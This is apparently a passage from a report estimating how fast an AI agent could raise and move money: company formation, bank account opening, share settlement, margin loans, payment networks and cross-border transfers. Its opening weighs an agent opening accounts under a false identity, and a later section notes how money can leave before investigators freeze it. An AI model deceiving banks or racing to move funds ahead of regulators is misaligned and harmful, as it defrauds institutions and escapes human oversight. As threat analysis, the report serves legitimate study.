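Using a false identity removes the need to find a willing person, but it doesn't make the bank process the application any faster. The bank may reject the application, or it may open the account, discover the deception later and freeze the money in it. An estimate that assumes a false identity therefore needs to include both how long the account takes to open and how long it is likely to stay usable.

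### The first $1 million from a new company

This example estimates how long it would take to register a new UK company, open an account and send $1 million to a supplier. The bank times below are the published averages. The other figures are assumptions: one day to verify the directors and incorporate, two days to prepare the application, one day for the money to arrive once the account opens, and two days for the bank to review the payment. The money can arrive while the company waits for internet banking, so only the longer of those two waits counts toward the total.

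| Stage | Metro Bank | Lloyds Bank | NatWest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and incorporation (assumed) | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Preparing the application (assumed) | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Opening the account | 0 days | 6 days | 23 days |
| Internet banking or arrival of money, whichever is longer | 1 day | 5 days | 16 days |
| Review of the payment (assumed) | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
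| **Total** | **6 days** | **16 days** | **44 days** |

An AI that prepared the application instantly would save two days at each bank, which is a third of the total time at Metro Bank but less than 5% at NatWest. Choosing Metro Bank over NatWest would save 38 days, if Metro Bank accepted the company. The AI could also apply to several banks at once and use whichever account opened first.

These totals are probably too low for this company. The published averages come from ordinary businesses, few of which try to send $1 million in their first week. A bank would probably ask where the money came from, and getting a satisfactory answer could take longer than all the other stages combined. If the bank also limited the new account to $100,000 a day, the payment would take ten daily instalments. That would add nine days, bringing the totals to 15, 25 and 53 days, and the supplier might not ship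 anything until the last instalment arrived.

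## Turning market gains and sales income into spendable cash

An agent that sells shares at a profit can see the gain within a second, but in the US it normally has to wait until the next business day for the cash. Income from card sales usually takes longer, and a new business may wait a week or two for its first payout.

### From a share sale to a bank balance

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's brokerage account and sells shares in a large US firm. The broker sends the order to an exchange or a trading firm, which typically finds a buyer within milliseconds. Selling a very large order all at once would push the price down, so traders often spread such orders over hours or days.

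The trade then goes to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), the clearing house for US shares. NSCC steps in between the two brokers, so neither depends on the other to pay. Its guarantee applies immediately, according to PostTrade 360, but doesn't give the seller cash to spend.

The clearing house then nets each broker's trades. If a broker's customers bought $100 million of shares and sold $97 million, the broker owes only the $3 million difference. Across the US market, netting reduces the amount brokers have to pay by about 98%. It is also one reason for the overnight wait, because the clearing house has to collect the day's trades before it can offset them. Settling each trade instantly would lose most of that saving, and buyers would need the full price in advance.

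Share sales settle one business day after the trade as delivery versus payment, meaning that the shares move only if the money does. Brokers' banks usually pay the net sums late in the afternoon of settlement day. Some brokers let customers withdraw the proceeds that morning, in effect lending them the money for a few hours. Others wait until the morning after settlement.

| Step | Typical time for a US share |
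|---|---|
| Execution | Milliseconds, or hours to days for a very large order |
| Clearing house's guarantee | Seconds |
| Netting | Overnight |
| Delivery versus payment | Next business day |
| Broker's release of the cash | Morning of settlement day, or the morning after |
| Transfer to a bank | Minutes to a day after release |

### Settlement cycles

Settlement one business day after the trade is called T+1. The US moved from T+2 to T+1 on 28 May 2024 (FINRA, *Final Reminder*, 2024). The EU still uses T+2 but will move to T+1 on 11 October 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025), according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). The UK and Switzerland plan to switch on the same day.

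European firms have to speed up their paperwork before settlement gets faster. Societe Generale's *Regulatory T+1 Takes Effect in Europe in December 2026* (2026) gives 7 December 2026 as the expected deadline for new rules on allocation and confirmation, when investment firms tell brokers which clients a trade is for and agree its details. Sellers of European shares should still expect to wait two business days for payment until October 2027.

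| What the agent sells | When the cash normally settles |
|---|---|
| US, Canadian and Mexican shares | T+1 |
| Indian shares | T+1, with optional same-day settlement for some |
| Mainland Chinese shares | T+1 for the cash, though the shares move the same day |
| EU, UK and Swiss shares | T+2 until 11 October 2027 |
| US and UK government bonds | T+1, or the same day if both sides agree |
| US-listed options | T+1 |
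| Futures | Gains credited daily, usually by the next morning |
| Currencies (ordinary "spot" trades) | T+2 for most pairs, T+1 for US against Canadian dollars |

The US T+1 rule excludes government securities, as KPMG notes, but Treasury bonds already settled the next day by market custom. With futures, unlike shares, the clearing house collects losses and pays out gains every day while the position is open, so a trader can withdraw some of the profit before closing the trade. Privately negotiated derivatives pay out on the dates set in their contracts.

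Currency trades can become the slowest step. If an agent sells US shares on Monday to pay a German supplier, the dollars arrive on Tuesday. But if it buys the euros on Monday in an ordinary spot trade, they arrive on Wednesday. The agent would have to arrange a faster currency trade, probably at a slightly worse price, to get the euros on Tuesday.

### Longer trading hours and tokenised shares

US share trading now runs for much more of the week. NSCC extended its clearing hours in June 2026 and now operates from 8 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, New York time, according to its parent company, DTCC (2026). Nasdaq and NYSE Arca then scheduled 23-hour weekday trading to start on 6 December, according to National Law Review's *23/5 Trading Begins Sunday* (2026). Their new overnight session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and generally accepts only limit orders, which set the worst price the trader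 will take.

The longer trading hours let the agent lock in a price overnight, but it doesn't get paid any sooner than if it sold the next day. DTCC's *UTC 24 x 5 Extended Trading Hours* explains that the clearing house treats trades after 8 p.m. on Sunday as Monday's, and that the same cut-off applies on other nights. A sale at 9.30 p.m. on Monday therefore counts as Tuesday's and settles on Wednesday, as a sale on Tuesday afternoon would.

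Tokenised shares, which are recorded as tokens on a blockchain, might eventually change the settlement cycle, but the largest projects have mostly not changed it so far. New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rules let traders ask for tokens when they place an order, but the depository creates the tokens only after ordinary settlement (Free Writings, 2026). The exchange also plans a separate venue with instant settlement. In late October, DTCC launched its own tokenisation service for securities that its depository already holds (DTCC, 2026).

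Faster settlement is arriving on some blockchain venues. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, gave certain venues of this kind a five-year exemption from registering as exchanges. Legal 500's *The SEC's Innovation Exemption* (2026) describes 24-hour access and almost instant settlement on them. OKXICE, a joint venture between the crypto exchange OKX and the NYSE's owner, opened one on 23 November with 113 assets, according to The Block's *OKXICE launches tokenized securities venue with 113 assets confirmed for 24/7 trading* (2026). But 67 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, had refused to let the venue offer their shares.

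These venues can also handle only small volumes. Mondaq's *SEC Issues ‘Innovation Exemption’ For On-Chain Trading Of Tokenized NMS Stocks* explains that, for shares in the most heavily traded group, a venue may trade no more than 0.25% of a share's average daily volume. For a share with $1 billion of trading a day, the cap is about $2.5 million, shared among all the venue's customers. Someone selling $50 million of that share there would need at least 20 days, even if nobody else traded it. A venue can exceed the cap once without penalty, but after that each breach forces it to stop trading the share for three months.

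The seller also receives another token, probably a stablecoin, and still has to exchange it for bank money. Other projects may remove some of these limits. Morningstar's *NYSE Affiliate to Launch 24/7 Tokenized Stock Trading This Month* (2026) reports that Nasdaq is developing its own platform. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Grants Temporary Exemptive Order for Clearing Agency Registration* (2026) reports that the SEC has permitted a unit of the blockchain company Paxos to settle a limited category of securities on a private blockchain for up to 18 months. For now, T+1 is the right estimate of how fast an agent could cash in a large holding of US shares.

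### Spending before settlement

A margin account lets a customer borrow from the broker against the securities in it. The broker can then advance the sale money on the day of the trade and charge interest until settlement. The agent may not even need to sell. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation T, a customer can generally withdraw

W = E − 0.5 × V

where V is the market value of the shares and E is the customer's equity, meaning that value minus any debt to the broker. A company that owns $50 million of shares and owes nothing could withdraw up to 50 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 million. Brokers can set stricter limits, and often do when most of the money is in one share.

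A rising share price can let an agent borrow against its shares and spend the money before it has realised any gain, so an analyst who checks only sales records could miss this money. The loan also makes the position riskier, because the broker can demand more money or sell the shares without asking if the price falls far enough.

A cash account has no such loan, but the customer can still sell one share and immediately use the unsettled proceeds to buy another. If the customer then sells the second share before the first sale settles, the broker records a violation and may restrict the account after several violations. Paying for shares only with the proceeds of selling those same shares is called "free-riding" and normally leads to a 90-day restriction, during which the customer can buy only with settled cash. Under T+1, an agent that follows these rules can turn over the money in a cash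 account only about once per business day, roughly as fast as the cash becomes available to withdraw.

### What slows a withdrawal

Brokers often let customers trade with a new deposit immediately but stop them from withdrawing it for about a week, because the customer's bank could still return the deposit. If the customer had already withdrawn the money, the broker would lose it. Brokers usually send money only to a bank account in the customer's name, so paying a supplier takes two transfers, one to the customer's bank account and another to the supplier.

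US exchanges can cancel a trade before it settles if the price was clearly a mistake. Traders generally have 30 minutes to ask for a review, so an agent that profits from someone else's typing error may lose the entire gain an hour later.

Regulators' surveillance teams look for profits from trades that seem too well timed. They usually need weeks or months to build a case, and by then the trader has often had time to withdraw the money. Trading before a takeover is easier to spot, because investigators know from the announcement which share and which days to examine.

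The SEC moved unusually fast in a 2012 case. On 19 July, Well Advantage, a Hong Kong company, bought more than 830,000 shares in the Canadian oil company Nexen. On 23 July, the Chinese state oil company CNOOC announced that it would buy Nexen, and the shares rose by about 52%, giving Well Advantage a paper profit of more than $7 million. On 27 July, less than 24 hours after Well Advantage placed an order to sell its whole position, the SEC obtained an emergency court order freezing more than $38 million belonging to the company and other traders. In October, Well Advantage agreed to pay about $14.2 million to settle the case.

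US shares settled on T+3 at the time, so cash from a sale on Thursday 26 July would not have arrived until the following Tuesday. Under T+1 it would have arrived on Friday, the day of the freeze. Faster settlement helps honest sellers but gives investigators less time before the money can leave the broker. A court can still freeze the money after that, but investigators have to find it first.

### Income from sales

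When a customer pays by card, the customer's bank approves the payment within seconds. The merchant's payment processor usually sends the day's sales in a batch, and the banks settle them through the card network over the next day or two. The processor takes its fees and pays the merchant on its own schedule.

That schedule depends heavily on the merchant's history with the processor. Stripe, a payment processor, normally pays US merchants two business days after a sale, but a new merchant's first payout usually comes 7 to 14 days after its first sale. Established merchants can often pay a fee to receive some of their money within about half an hour. PayPal can hold a new seller's money for up to 21 days, though it may release it earlier if the seller proves delivery. Amazon commonly holds a seller's money until a week after delivery.

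Processors hold money back because customers can dispute card payments for months (through chargebacks), and the processor may have to cover the refund if the merchant has disappeared. For riskier merchants, processors often add a rolling reserve. They keep a fraction r of each day's sales S and release it n days later. With steady sales, the amount in reserve grows until it reaches

H = r × S × n

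If a payment processor holds back 10% of each day's sales for 180 days, a merchant that sells $100,000 a day at first receives only $90,000 a day, before fees. After 180 days, the reserve reaches $1.8 million and stops growing, because the processor releases $10,000 each day as it withholds another $10,000. From then on, the merchant receives $100,000 a day, before fees.

At $90,000 a day, this merchant needs 112 days of sales to collect $10 million. If each payout arrives two days after the sale, the full amount arrives in about 114 days, and a two-week wait for the first payout would barely change that. For the first $10,000, though, the two-week wait would account for nearly all of the delay. The merchant also has to pay for whatever it sells, so $10 million of receipts might leave only $1 million or $2 million to spend on something else.

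A new merchant would probably not reach $100,000 a day in sales without attracting attention. Payment processors compare sales with the merchant's own forecast, and a sudden jump can lead them to review the account, hold more money in reserve or stop payouts. Selling to other companies by invoice avoids card reserves, but business customers commonly take 30 to 60 days to pay.

### $10 million on a Friday afternoon

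In this example, an agent sells $50 million of US shares for its company at 3 p.m. New York time on a Friday, for a gain of $10 million. The agent will use the gain to pay a supplier's invoice. The company owns the shares outright and has used the same broker for years. We assume that no bank or broker stops to review the payment, and that the money reaches the supplier one hour after the broker releases it.

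| Situation | Broker releases cash | Invoice paid | Hours after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin account, broker lends against the sale | Friday, 3 p.m. | Friday, 4 p.m. | 1 |
| Cash account, release on the morning of settlement | Monday, 9 a.m. | Monday, 10 a.m. | 67 |
| Cash account, release the morning after settlement | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 91 |
| Shares in a T+2 market, release on the morning of settlement | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Tuesday, 10 a.m. | 91 |

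The agent could therefore spend the cash from 4 p.m. on Friday at the earliest if the broker lends the money, and from 10 a.m. on Monday if it doesn't. A public holiday on Monday would add 24 hours to every row except the first. Trading faster wouldn't help, because any sale before 8 p.m. on Friday settles on Monday. But if the agent needed until Monday to find buyers for all $50 million, the last of the cash would arrive a business day later.

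The company will probably owe tax on the gain. A US broker doesn't normally withhold that tax from a US company, so the agent could spend the full $10 million on Monday and leave the company to find the money for the tax bill later.

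## Moving money within a country

In the last example, $10 million reached the supplier an hour after the broker released it. That is realistic for a wire between two US banks on a weekday afternoon. An instant payment takes seconds, while a batch payment may not arrive until the next business day or later. These payment methods also differ in their operating hours and maximum payment size.

| Route | When the recipient gets the money | Operating hours | Network limit per payment | Finality |
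|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNow and RTP (US instant payments) | Within seconds | Always open | $10 million | On settlement |
| Fedwire (US wire) | Minutes to hours, or the next business day | 9 p.m. the evening before each business day to 7 p.m., New York time | Just under $10 billion | On settlement |
| Same Day ACH (US batch) | Same business day | Business days, with cut-off times | $1 million, due to rise | Returns possible for days |
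| Standard ACH (US batch) | 1 to 2 business days | Business days | Just under $100 million | Returns possible for days |
| US cheque | Often 2 business days, longer for large sums | Business days | None | Can bounce after the money appears |
| EU instant payment | Within 10 seconds | Always open | None since October 2025 | On settlement |
| UK Faster Payments | Usually seconds, sometimes up to 2 hours | Always open | £1 million | For the customer, once the recipient's bank accepts |
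| UPI (India) | Within seconds | Always open | ₹100,000 for most payments | For the customer, at once; banks settle later |
| Pix (Brazil) | Within seconds | Always open | None nationally | On settlement |

These are the networks' own limits. Most banks set lower ones for their customers.

### Wires

Fedwire settles payments one at a time, and its limit is high enough for almost any purchase. The average payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Action To Expand Fedwire Funds Service and National Settlement Service* (2025). The median was only about $18,000, because banks also use Fedwire for ordinary customers' transfers. Large banks have a private alternative called CHIPS, which moved a record $2.97 trillion on 28 November 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Clearing House Marks Record $2.97 Trillion Day of Payments* (2025).

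Fedwire operates 22 hours a day on business days, but banks don't have to handle wires for all of those hours. If a wire arrives while the recipient's bank is closed for wires, the Fed still credits that bank's account and the transfer is final, but the bank can wait until its next business day to act on the wire. US law gives the bank until the business day after it receives a wire to make the money available.

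Fedwire's longer closure is at the weekend, when it shuts for 50 hours, from 7 p.m. on Friday to 9 p.m. on Sunday. A Monday holiday extends this to 74 hours. The Fed plans to open Fedwire on Sundays and weekday holidays starting in 2028 or 2029, which would cut the normal weekend closure to 26 hours.

The Fed originally proposed opening every day of the year. Most large banks that commented supported this, while most small ones objected, mainly because of staffing costs. The Fed kept Saturday closed for now, partly to give banks time to maintain their systems and partly because financial firms have used the weekend pause to deal with market stress. It may consider opening seven days a week, but no sooner than two years after the first change.

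Opening the wire system on Sundays may not help every supplier. Banks will be free to stay closed that day, and the law on making funds available will still not count Sunday as a business day, so a bank could treat a wire received on Sunday as if it arrived on Monday and release the money on Tuesday.

### Batch payments and cheques

ACH is the US batch system, which companies use for wages, bills and many payments to suppliers. The payer's bank puts its customers' payments into a file and sends it to an operator, either the Fed or The Clearing House, a private company. The operator sorts the payments by receiving bank, and the banks settle the totals at set times. Standard ACH payments usually settle the next business day. Same Day ACH has several earlier settlement times, each with its own cut-off.

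Batch payments are slower than instant ones but move far more money in total. ACH carried 8.9 billion payments worth $24.1 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Nacha reports growth in same-day ACH payments* (2026). That is about 32 times the combined value of FedNow and RTP payments. Same Day ACH is growing quickly. It handled 470.4 million payments worth $1.3 trillion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Same Day ACH Volume Jumps 37% as Businesses Fill the Gap* (2026). The average payment was about $2,800.

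Neither ACH nor cheques settle at weekends, and the Fed has no current plans to change that. Many banks told the Fed that weekend batches would be redundant now that instant payments exist.

Cheques are the worst way to make a quick purchase. The seller's bank may make the money available before it learns that the cheque has bounced, so a careful seller will hold on to expensive goods until that risk has passed. The number and value of cheques were both still falling in the Federal Reserve's latest payments study (2026).

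### How an instant payment settles

The US has two instant payment systems. The Clearing House launched RTP in 2017, and the Fed launched FedNow in July 2023. A FedNow payment goes through these steps within seconds:

1. The payer's bank checks the order and the customer's balance, then sends a payment message to FedNow.
2. FedNow checks the message and asks the recipient's bank whether it will take the payment.
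3. The recipient's bank confirms that the account exists and accepts or refuses. It can also accept but hold the money back from its customer while it looks into a concern.
4. FedNow moves the money from the payer's bank to the recipient's bank, using the accounts that both hold at the Fed. The payment is now final.
5. FedNow notifies both banks, and the recipient can spend the money.

The payer's bank must have enough money, or enough credit from the Fed, before the fourth step. This protects the recipient's bank, which is about to give its customer money the customer can withdraw immediately. If the banks settled a day later and the payer's bank failed overnight, the recipient's bank could lose the whole amount.

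RTP instead protects the recipient's bank by having participating banks put money in advance into a joint account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. RTP keeps a ledger of each bank's balance in that account. A payment lowers the sending bank's balance and raises the receiving bank's, as the Federal Reserve Board's *Order Concerning the Payment of Interest on RTP Joint Account Balances* explains. A bank therefore needs a balance to send payments but not to receive them, and it can use the money it receives to send further payments.

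FedNow draws on the account a bank already uses for its other Fed payments. Wang and Phan (2026) argue in *FedNow and the Development of U.S. Fast Payments* that this is easier for small banks, which don't have to set aside a separate pool of money.

Some payments look instant but settle later. Wang and Phan give the example of Zelle, a US service for paying other people, which updates both customers' balances immediately but may settle later through ACH. In such cases, the recipient's bank usually advances the money until the payment settles. The recipient can spend the money as quickly as if it had settled instantly, but the bank has a reason to keep limits low because it is in effect making a loan.

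### What higher limits have changed

RTP's limit per payment started at $25,000 and has been $10 million since February 2025. FedNow's limit rose from $500,000 to $1 million in mid-2025 and to $10 million that November. A company can now pay for many large purchases with one instant payment each, if its bank allows it.

The average RTP payment rose from $842 in January 2025 to more than $4,000 in June, according to American Banker's *FedNow to raise transaction limit to $10 million* (2025). That suggests the old $1 million limit had been preventing some large payments.

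There is no similar jump in FedNow's figures. It settled 8.4 million payments worth $853 billion in 2025, an average of about $101,000, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). The total value fell by 18% in the last quarter, even though the limit rose tenfold midway through that quarter. For the second quarter of 2026, Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow* (2026) shows 83% more payments than in the quarter before but only 1.3% more money, so the average payment dropped to about $55,000. Perhaps few customers want to send millions this way, or perhaps their banks won't let them; the totals fit either explanation.

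### Many banks can receive but not send

An instant payment works only if the payer's bank can send on a network that the recipient's bank has joined. More than 1,800 US banks and credit unions now use FedNow, about a fifth of the total, and about 1,280 use RTP. Many have signed up only to receive. RTP has 156 institutions authorised to send, or about 12% of its members, according to Banking Dive (2026). The Fed wouldn't say how many can send on FedNow. Its payments arm has said the number has tripled since launch (Federal Reserve Financial Services' *5 FedNow® Service Developments You May Have Missed* (2025)), but that is hard to interpret without a starting figure.

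Banks hesitate to offer sending because it is riskier than receiving. A bank that sends a fraudulent payment can't simply cancel it. Sending also requires more technical work.

Counting banks overstates the gap for customers, since large banks hold a big share of all accounts. RTP reaches about 70% of US accounts directly and FedNow about half. But the two networks don't connect, and only 837 institutions belonged to both when Wang and Phan counted. An agent paying from an existing company account may find that the company's bank offers no instant payments, or that the supplier's bank is on the other network.

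### Why money runs short at weekends

Instant payment systems stay open at weekends, but most of a bank's sources of extra money are closed. Fedwire and the markets in which banks borrow from one another are closed. The Fed's discount window, which lends to banks that need cash, is closed too, although the Fed is exploring whether to open it on more days. So a bank has to estimate on Friday how much its customers are likely to send before Sunday night.

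The most a bank can send by instant payment while these sources are closed is

S = B + R + K

where B is the money it has in place when they close, R is what it receives in instant payments and K is any extra credit or transfers it can arrange. The Fed offers eligible banks credit during the day, but charges a penalty if they still owe it overnight. Banks can also send each other money over FedNow to support instant payments, though another bank has to be willing to part with it.

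If a bank has $300 million in place on Friday evening, receives $100 million over the weekend and arranges no extra credit, it can send at most $400 million. That averages $8 million an hour over the 50 hours until Fedwire reopens, or about $5.4 million an hour over a 74-hour holiday weekend. If the bank's other customers send $320 million, only $80 million is left for one large payer.

The cap applies to each bank, not to the whole network. When one bank pays another, the total across banks stays the same and the receiving bank can send more. The number of messages the network can handle doesn't limit large payments either. RTP handled 2.05 million payments on its busiest day, 13 February 2026, and reached its record value of $8.36 billion five days later, according to ABA Banking Journal's *RTP network surpasses 2M single-day payments* (2026). A thousand payments at the $10 million limit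 would total $10 billion, which is more than that record.

This matters more for smaller banks. The largest US banks keep tens of billions of dollars or more at the Fed, so a single customer's $100 million FedNow payment would use less than 1% of that balance. But more than 96% of the institutions on FedNow have less than $10 billion in assets, according to Ziadeh (2026). For a bank with $1 billion in assets, the same payment would equal a tenth of its assets, and the bank might not have that much at the Fed on any day.

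### $100 million on a Sunday

Suppose an agent wants to send a supplier $100 million from its company's account at noon on a Sunday, New York time. Both banks are on the same instant payment network, and the company's bank lets it send up to the network's limit of $10 million per payment, so the agent needs ten payments. If each takes ten seconds and the bank sends them one after another, the supplier has all the money in 100 seconds.

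A single wire can carry the whole amount, but it can't be sent immediately. If the payer's bank starts sending wires at 9 a.m. on Monday and the transfer takes an hour, the money arrives at 10 a.m., 22 hours after the agent wanted to send it. If both banks handle wires overnight, the wire could leave at 9 p.m. on Sunday and arrive by 10 p.m. The instant payments save between 10 and 22 hours.

A shortage of liquidity could remove most of the time saved. At the bank with $80 million to spare, eight of the ten payments go through and the last two wait, possibly until the bank can bring in more money after Fedwire opens on Sunday evening. The agent would still have moved most of the money hours earlier than a wire could.

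The bank's own limit is more likely to stop the plan. If the bank lets the company send $5 million a day by instant payment, sending the full $100 million takes 20 days. Monday's wire would be much faster. With a limit like this, instant payment gets the first $5 million to the supplier a day early but doesn't speed up the other $95 million.

If nobody at the supplier checks the account before 9 a.m. on Monday, paying on Sunday saves only one hour compared with the 10 a.m. wire.

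### Instant payments in other countries

A 2024 EU regulation required banks in the euro area to receive instant euro payments from January 2025 and to send them from October 2025, at any hour and within ten seconds. Banks can't charge more for these payments than for ordinary transfers. Most banks elsewhere in the EU have until 2027 to comply. The scheme that most banks use for instant payments dropped its €100,000 limit in October 2025, but customers can set their own limits. Instant payments already made up roughly a fifth of euro credit transfers by the end of 2024.

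Britain's Faster Payments system carried about 5 billion payments worth roughly £4 trillion in 2024. Its limit is £1 million per payment, though many banks set much lower limits. Customers usually get their money in seconds, but the banks settle only the net amounts they owe each other, three times a day on weekdays. Each bank has a cap on how much it can owe between settlements, and must back the cap with cash at the Bank of England. A bank's net outflows therefore build up towards its cap from Friday evening to Monday morning, causing much the same weekend squeeze as in the US.

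India's UPI handled about 172 billion payments worth ₹247 trillion in 2024, but most of its payments can't exceed ₹100,000 (a little over $1,000), though some categories, such as taxes and hospital bills, have higher limits. UPI is therefore of little use for buying machinery, and a company would use India's wire system, which has no upper limit and has operated around the clock since December 2020. Even the largest payments can settle on a Sunday if the payer's bank offers the service that day.

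Brazil's Pix has no national limit per payment and settles each one immediately at the central bank. It carried more than 60 billion payments worth about R$26 trillion in 2024. Most are small, averaging around $92 in Wang and Phan's comparison. After criminals began forcing people to make transfers, the central bank limited individuals by default to sending R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m.

When instant payments have a low limit, large payments still have to go through the batch system. In the Philippines, for example, the instant system, InstaPay, allows 50,000 pesos per payment, less than $1,000. In the first ten months of 2026, it carried 7.24 billion payments worth 14.46 trillion pesos, according to Daily Tribune's *Digital payments hit P28.66T as transfers surge 45%* (2026). PESONet, the batch system, moved almost as much money, 14.21 trillion pesos, in only 112 million payments. A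 company paying a supplier 50 million pesos would need 1,000 InstaPay transfers, or one PESONet payment that arrives with the next batch.

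## Sending money abroad

FedNow, Pix and similar systems connect banks within one country or currency area. A payment abroad usually has to go through correspondent banks, but most of the delay comes at the recipient's own bank.

### How correspondent banks pass money along

Suppose a company in Ohio owes $5 million to a supplier abroad. The company's bank has no account with the supplier's bank, but both keep dollar accounts at the same large New York bank. The payment then takes four steps:

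1. The company's bank checks the order, takes $5 million from the company's account and sends a payment message to the New York bank.
2. The New York bank screens the names in the message against sanctions lists. It then takes $5 million from the account of the company's bank and adds it to the account of the supplier's bank.
3. The supplier's bank receives the message, screens the names again and checks that the supplier's account exists.
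4. The supplier's bank converts the dollars into local currency, if the supplier wants that, and credits the supplier's account.

The dollars stay in New York. The supplier's bank has $5 million more in its account there and owes the supplier the same value at home.

The chain gets longer if the two banks have no correspondent in common. Their correspondents then have to pay each other, using Fedwire or CHIPS if the payment is in dollars. A bank in a small country may reach New York only through a larger bank in its region. Each extra bank screens the payment itself and has its own operating hours.

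Sometimes the company's bank sends a message straight to the supplier's bank while the money travels separately through correspondent banks. The supplier's bank may then get the message hours before the money, and a cautious bank will wait for the money before crediting the supplier.

The currency can be exchanged before the money is sent or after it arrives. The company's bank can often sell the company a widely traded currency, such as euros or yen, from its own holdings the same day. Some governments allow only licensed banks inside the country to exchange their currency, so the conversion has to wait until the dollars arrive.

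Resolving a question about a payment can take much longer than the payment itself. If a bank in the middle of the chain thinks the supplier's name resembles one on a sanctions list, it asks the previous bank, which may have to ask the bank before it, and so on back to the company making the payment. Even if the company's AI agent answers immediately, the answer returns through the same banks and waits in a queue at each one. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, a correspondent bank stopped one of the payments by questioning it.

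### The one-hour target

In 2021 the G20 governments set speed targets for payments abroad. By the end of 2027, recipients should get 75% of payments within one hour and the rest within one business day. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, tracks the results. It classes payments of $100,000 or more as wholesale, and most of the purchases relevant to this report are that large.

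Banks credited 50.6% of wholesale payments over Swift to the recipient within an hour in 2024, and 92% within one business day, according to the FSB's *Annual Progress Report on Meeting the Targets for Cross-border Payments* (2024). Swift's data also showed about 90% of these payments reaching the recipient's bank within an hour, but many were not credited to the recipient's account until later.

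The supplier's bank credited only 56% of payments within an hour of receiving them, so no more than 56% could have completed the whole journey in an hour. Multiplying the exact shares for the two legs, 90.4% and 56%, gives 50.6%, the same as the measured result. We would expect a similar figure if delays in one leg had little to do with delays in the other. The exact match is partly luck, because a payment that spends 40 minutes in each leg takes less than an hour in each but misses the one-hour target by taking 80 minutes in total.

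Swift reports that 75% of payments reach the recipient's bank within ten minutes. It has described this as well ahead of the G20 target, which is too generous because the target covers the whole journey to the customer's account.

Banks are still far from the target by the FSB's measure. The FSB's 2026 figures used here come from *海外送金の費用、3年でほぼ変わらず FSBがG20目標の2026年進捗報告* (2026), a Japanese news article by 日本時事新聞 on the FSB's latest progress report.

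| Year | Credited within one hour | Credited within one business day |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53.8% | 92.7% |
| 2024 | 50.6% | 92% |
| 2026 | 57% | 93.9% |
| Target for end-2027 | 75% | 100% |

The dip in 2024 was partly due to a change in how Swift measures payment times. Swift leaves out non-business days, and that year it began counting public holidays on which banks were open, which made some payments look slower. Some banks also report their credits to Swift in batches, so the recorded time can be later than the real one.

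The one-hour share rose by 3.2 percentage points from 2023 to 2026, or about one point a year. At that pace it would reach 75% in about 2043. The true rise was probably larger, because the stricter counting of holidays applied only to the later years, but no plausible correction would bring the share to 75% by the end of 2027.

The FSB had already reached much the same conclusion in October 2025, when its *G20 Roadmap for Enhancing Cross-border Payments* (2025) said global improvements were unlikely to meet the 2027 timetable. Martin Moloney, the FSB's deputy secretary general, told Reuters that the targets were "not going to be hit by 2027". According to 日本時事新聞, the 2026 report, published on 16 November, found that improvements for users were gradual and uneven. The FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border* (2026) assigns most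 of the remaining work to national authorities and private firms.

The slowest 6% of payments may matter more than the missed target in estimating how fast an agent could spend. Suppose a project needs parts from ten foreign suppliers and each payment has a 93.9% chance of arriving within one business day. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten arrive in that time is 0.939¹⁰, or about 53%. A project that can't start until every supplier is paid would therefore wait longer than one business day almost half the time.

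### Why some countries are slower

Most of the difference between regions comes from the last bank. The 2024 figures in this table cover only the time that bank took to credit its customer. The 2026 figures, from 日本時事新聞, are the shares of payments into each region that were completed within an hour.

| Receiving region | Last leg within one hour, 2024 | Credited within one hour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
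| North America | 81.8% | 74.2% |
| Asia-Pacific | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Africa | 24.7% | 26% |

North America has almost reached the one-hour target. In Africa, about a quarter of payments in 2024 spent more than a business day at the last bank alone. Speeds also vary between countries within a region. In a third of the 40 receiving markets Swift studied, the typical wait at the last bank was around an hour. Many of the others had a mix of fast and very slow payments.

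Opening hours explain part of this. The last bank may process payments in batches, or it may need a local settlement system that closes overnight. Payments sent west therefore tend to arrive sooner. In winter, a payment that leaves Singapore at 4 p.m. can reach London at 8 a.m. the same day, as the working day begins, while one that leaves London at 4 p.m. reaches Singapore at midnight.

Capital controls, which limit moving money into or out of a country, can cause much longer delays. The bank may have to verify who the recipient is and what the payment is for, and can't release the money until it has the right documents. The IMF and the FSB surveyed and interviewed payment firms about the slowest countries with significant controls. According to the FSB, the firms confirmed that these checks can delay crediting by hours or even days, often longer than money-laundering checks do, because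 staff have to consider each payment individually.

Nilsson and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of capital controls from that of banks' offline hours, but these interviews are good evidence that the controls themselves cause delay. The interviews don't show how much of the world's slow crediting the controls cause, because the study deliberately chose the worst places and its statistical part was still unfinished in October 2025.

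Incompatible data formats also delay payments. In early 2024 many banks were still moving to ISO 20022, a standard format with separate fields for names, addresses and other details. A receiving bank that hadn't finished the move had to translate each message before its software could process it. Swift completed the change for international payments in November 2025. It considers better data one reason payments have become faster, according to the 2026 progress report.

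Better data should also reduce false alarms in sanctions screening. In June 2025 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, revised its rules so that standardised details of the payer and recipient stay with a payment through the whole payment chain. Financial firms have until the end of 2030 to comply fully.

Other rules make it harder to share data. In 2025, 23 jurisdictions (31% of those that replied) told the FSB and CPMI that they require firms to store certain data at home. In 2026, 39 did (48%). Eight of the 39 said that firms had no legal way to send the data abroad, so a bank there might be unable to answer a foreign correspondent bank's question even if it has the answer on file.

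### Connecting instant payment systems

Linking two countries' instant payment systems can avoid much of this chain. The payer's bank sends an instant payment in its own country's system, a participating firm exchanges the currency, and the recipient's bank receives an instant payment in the other country's system.

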